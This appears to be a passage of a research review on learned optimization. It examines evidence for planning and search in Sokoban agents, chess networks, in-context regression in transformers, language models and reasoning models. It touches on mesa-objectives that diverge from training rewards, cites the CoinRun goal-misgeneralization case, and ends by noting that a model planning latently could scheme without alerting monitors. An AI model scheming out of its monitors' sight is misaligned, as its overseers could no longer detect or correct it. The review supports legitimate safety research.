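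In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well, probably because a random recurrent network tends to reach a different state after each history. Matching states are therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

These results support Gwern Branwen's claim that such networks learn amortized Bayesian inference, but not the idea that they search. The experiment did not test how the networks turned their records into choices, but an ideal bandit player does not need to compare plans.

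There is also some doubt about how far the result extends. NeurIPS accepted the paper and the other reviewers were all positive, but the senior reviewer was sceptical of the tasks, writing in the 2020 meta-review that problems people can solve analytically "seem fundamentally different from problems of real significance". Mikulik and colleagues acknowledged that training might not reach the best policy on more complex tasks, and *Alchemy* provided an example the following year.

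Rabinowitz had already found, in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, that meta-trained networks, which are rewarded during training for learning new problems quickly, pick up a task's structure almost all at once instead of in stages. One task was to learn a set of linear relationships between inputs and outputs. An ordinary network learns the stronger relationships first, and the time each one takes is inversely proportional to its strength. The result shows that an inner learner need not be a slower or smaller copy of the algorithm that trained it. But this is not evidence of search either, because a system can update all its estimates at once without considering alternative actions.

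### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one sits on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban is therefore a much better task than a bandit for testing whether a network plans.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the DRC, a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well. Its memory is a stack of grids that match the board, and it updates them three times before each move. Its training was model-free, meaning that it had no simulator to plan with. The version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained received a reward of -0.1 for each step, +1 for placing a box on a target, -1 for removing one, and +10 for finishing the level, with no reward for planning itself.

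Whether any planning was spontaneous depends on the same distinctions as in the meta-RL case. The researchers did not write a planning procedure, but they chose a game in which players do badly if they fail to think ahead, and a network with extra time to compute. Guez and colleagues were also looking for planning, as their title, *An investigation of model-free planning*, shows.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off. The probes predicted these directions far better from the network's activations than from the picture of the board alone. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

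They then tried to change the plan in levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point toward the long one. As a control, they made edits of similar size with random probes. The table gives the share of levels the agent then solved by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, random edit | Box's route | Same, random edit |
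|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore used these plans to choose its moves. The plans also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting. In some levels the network first marked an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. It also formed plans on boards with extra boxes and on boards where walls appeared and disappeared. Bush and colleagues concluded that the procedure strongly resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

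In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues studied a similar network and agreed that it had a plan, but not that it searched. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. On difficult standard levels, their edits sent a box in a chosen direction about 49% of the time, and tended to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to about 82% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three alternative directions.

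They also found that the agent often walked in circles at the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. Training had apparently taught it to do this to get more time to plan. Its plan improved faster while it circled than at other times, and about three quarters of the early circles disappeared when the researchers let it compute for six steps without penalty before moving.

Despite this, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They found no evidence that it stored a value for each plan or held two plans at once. The time it needed for a level also did not track the number of positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

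A year later, several of the same researchers found part of what had been missing. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, no longer needed probes, because they could read the plan directly from the network's memory. Particular grids in the memory stand for particular directions. If the "down" grid has a high value at some square, a box on that square will go down. The network builds a plan from these values in four steps:

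1. It marks the first moves next to boxes and targets.
2. Its connections extend each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few moves, so that another path can form.
4. Where two paths conflict, each weakens the other until the stronger one remains.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, and then one faded. When the researchers cut the connections that let the paths weaken each other, both routes stayed active. Erasing the stored values of the 59 path grids at each step lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing those of the 37 other grids lowered it by 10.5%. To account for the larger number of path grids, the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, which still caused a drop of 41.3%. The main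 mechanisms also appeared in four more networks that the researchers trained from different random starting weights.

Understanding the procedure let the researchers extend it. The network had trained only on boards 10 squares wide. In 2024, after a change to its output stage, it could solve simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but no larger ones. In 2025 the researchers made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, and the network solved a level 40 squares wide.

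The network generates competing plans, discards those that hit obstacles and selects one, but it does not seem to score each complete plan and pick the highest. The winning route is generally the first to connect a box to a target, so a short route can win without anything measuring its length. The 2025 evidence comes closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of search than anything in the 2018 paper, but people who require an explicit comparison of values could still reasonably say that this isn't search in the narrow sense.

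The result does count against Byrnes's doubt that competitive optimizers would appear without being programmed. In the comments on *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, he gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which uses tree search because DeepMind programmed it to, not because a generic recurrent network discovered it. In Sokoban a competitive planner did appear, since Bush and colleagues report that DRC agents outperform MuZero, a DeepMind system with a programmed tree search. However, the DRC's grid-shaped memory suits a board game unusually well. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another game and in a different type of network, but wrote that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered".

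### The network's objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization* treats whether a trained system is an optimizer and what its objective is as separate questions. Taufeeque and colleagues address both in their 2025 paper. They state that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, citing the Sokoban network as the example, and that the network's learned values differ from its training reward.

The network's way of valuing routes differs slightly from the reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a long route should be worth less than a short one, but the values in the path grids do not reflect length. The network still tends to take short routes because they connect sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. They called the mismatch benign, and it hardly seems a case of pursuing the wrong goal, since the agent was still pushing boxes onto targets. The CoinRun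 agent that ran past its coin is a much better example of a wrong goal, although that result did not depend on showing that the agent searched.

### Look-ahead in chess

A chess network provides a second example of learned look-ahead, but its training makes it a weaker case of spontaneous planning. The main network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Jenner and colleagues tested this network in 2024. They chose tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves, and replaced activations on individual squares to see which squares affected the answer. Replacing activations on the squares where later moves in the winning line would end had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move.

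The network does this in a single pass, with no program moving pieces for it. But as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains, it is part of a larger engine that does use tree search. Engines of this type train the network to predict the moves that the tree search prefers. Training therefore rewarded the network for reproducing the results of planning, which the Sokoban rewards did not do. A network could also represent future moves in the best line without comparing several lines. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* adds that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so a researcher who finds look-ahead inside a network cannot assume that it decides the final move.

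### Optimization inside transformers

Another group of experiments looked for an optimization algorithm instead of a plan. Suppose a transformer sees a few pairs of numbers, such as (1, 3) and (2, 6), and then has to predict the partner of 4. The hidden rule is y = w × x, and the task is to find w. Gradient descent, the method behind most neural-network training, starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error:

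w(new) = w(old) + η × Σ (yᵢ − w(old) × xᵢ) × xᵢ

η sets the size of each step. If w starts at 0 and η is 0.1, w goes to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, approaching the correct value of 3. The prediction for 4 goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5, approaching 12.

In 2023 von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer can do this while its own weights stay fixed, with the w in the example existing only in the activations. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarizes the work as showing that one layer of self-attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine different parts of its input, can perform one step of gradient descent, and that ordinary training can find suitable weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes related results. Ahn and colleagues proved that in a simplified one-layer transformer, the best possible weights carry out a single step of gradient descent, rescaled to suit the data. With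 more layers, the network can take more steps. Other transformers learned more advanced procedures.

Von Oswald and colleagues called these "mesa-optimization algorithms". The name partly fits, because gradient descent is the kind of process Hubinger and colleagues had in mind when they described training as an optimizer. The transformer moves through possible values of w toward one with a lower error. But it is choosing a number to fit data, not an action or a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues objected in 2025 that this is not agentic behaviour.

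The training also makes the result less surprising. Researchers trained the networks on many regression problems and rewarded accurate predictions, so a network that could solve new ones would score well. This is Shah's argument about the best policy, applied to a different task. The best policy also does not require repeated steps, because dividing Σxᵢyᵢ by Σxᵢ² gives w directly (here, 15/5 = 3). A network that used this formula would make excellent predictions without trying intermediate values, so researchers had to examine weights and activations as well as answers.

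It is less clear how large language models learn from examples in a prompt. *When Context Sticks* lists several accounts. In one, the model in effect fine-tunes itself as it reads. In another, it performs a kind of Bayesian inference about which task it faces. A third relies on "induction heads", parts of a transformer that can find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and use what came next. These accounts may describe different parts of the same process, and only the first involves anything like an inner optimizer.

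### Planning ahead in language models

Hanna and Ameisen looked directly for plans in language models. By their definition, a model does latent planning when it has an internal representation of a future word that both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. In their simplest test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The best continuation is "an accountant", but the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant".

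The researchers tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. The smallest always chose "a". The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. In this model, they found features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) for "accountant" that were active before it chose the article. When they switched such features off, the model was less likely to choose "an" correctly. When they made the features five times as strong in cases where a model had failed, it did much better.

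Longer plans were rare. The researchers gave the models 985 opening lines and asked for a second line that rhymed. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom built the line around it. An earlier study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had found this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After an opening line that ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active in advance and influenced the rest of the second line as well as its last word.

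These models had been trained mostly to predict text, which rewards planning only indirectly, because "an" is a good prediction only if a suitable word follows. The ability also grew with model size. But while the experiments show a model working toward one word, they don't show it comparing "accountant" with "bookkeeper" and choosing the better plan, so they are much weaker evidence of search than of planning.

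### Search in written reasoning

Search is easier to see in reasoning models, which are language models that write out their steps before answering. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, often on problems with answers that a program can check. If a user asks such a model to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, it may write down several combinations, reject those that fail and reach 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). This is search by almost any definition, since the model generates candidates and compares each with an explicit target. Bush and colleagues saw a parallel between their agent's revised plans and the written self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

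There is a good case that this shows people who expected training to produce search were right. Nobody programs the order in which the model tries combinations, and the weights stay fixed while it works. Rewarding correct answers was enough to make this kind of trial and error more common. Some safety researchers had expected training to favour rules of thumb because search uses so much computation, but on hard problems the extra computation has turned out to be worthwhile.

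However, this search differs from the kind that worried people in 2020. The models' training data already included a great deal of human writing in which people try things and correct themselves, so reinforcement learning did not have to produce the method from scratch. Their developers also wanted them to reason at length, which makes this a poor example of an optimizer that arises by accident. The target usually comes from the user, too. If the user asks for 25 instead of 24, the same model will search for 25. A mesa-objective in the original sense is part of the trained model, and a user cannot replace it with a different request.

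The written search does not show whether the model has an objective of its own that influences which options it writes down or how it judges them. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that whether they internally optimize a goal is unresolved. Where the search happens also matters for safety, because people can read a written comparison of plans, although it may leave out some of what influenced the answer. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model able to plan without writing anything down could scheme without alerting the systems that monitor it.
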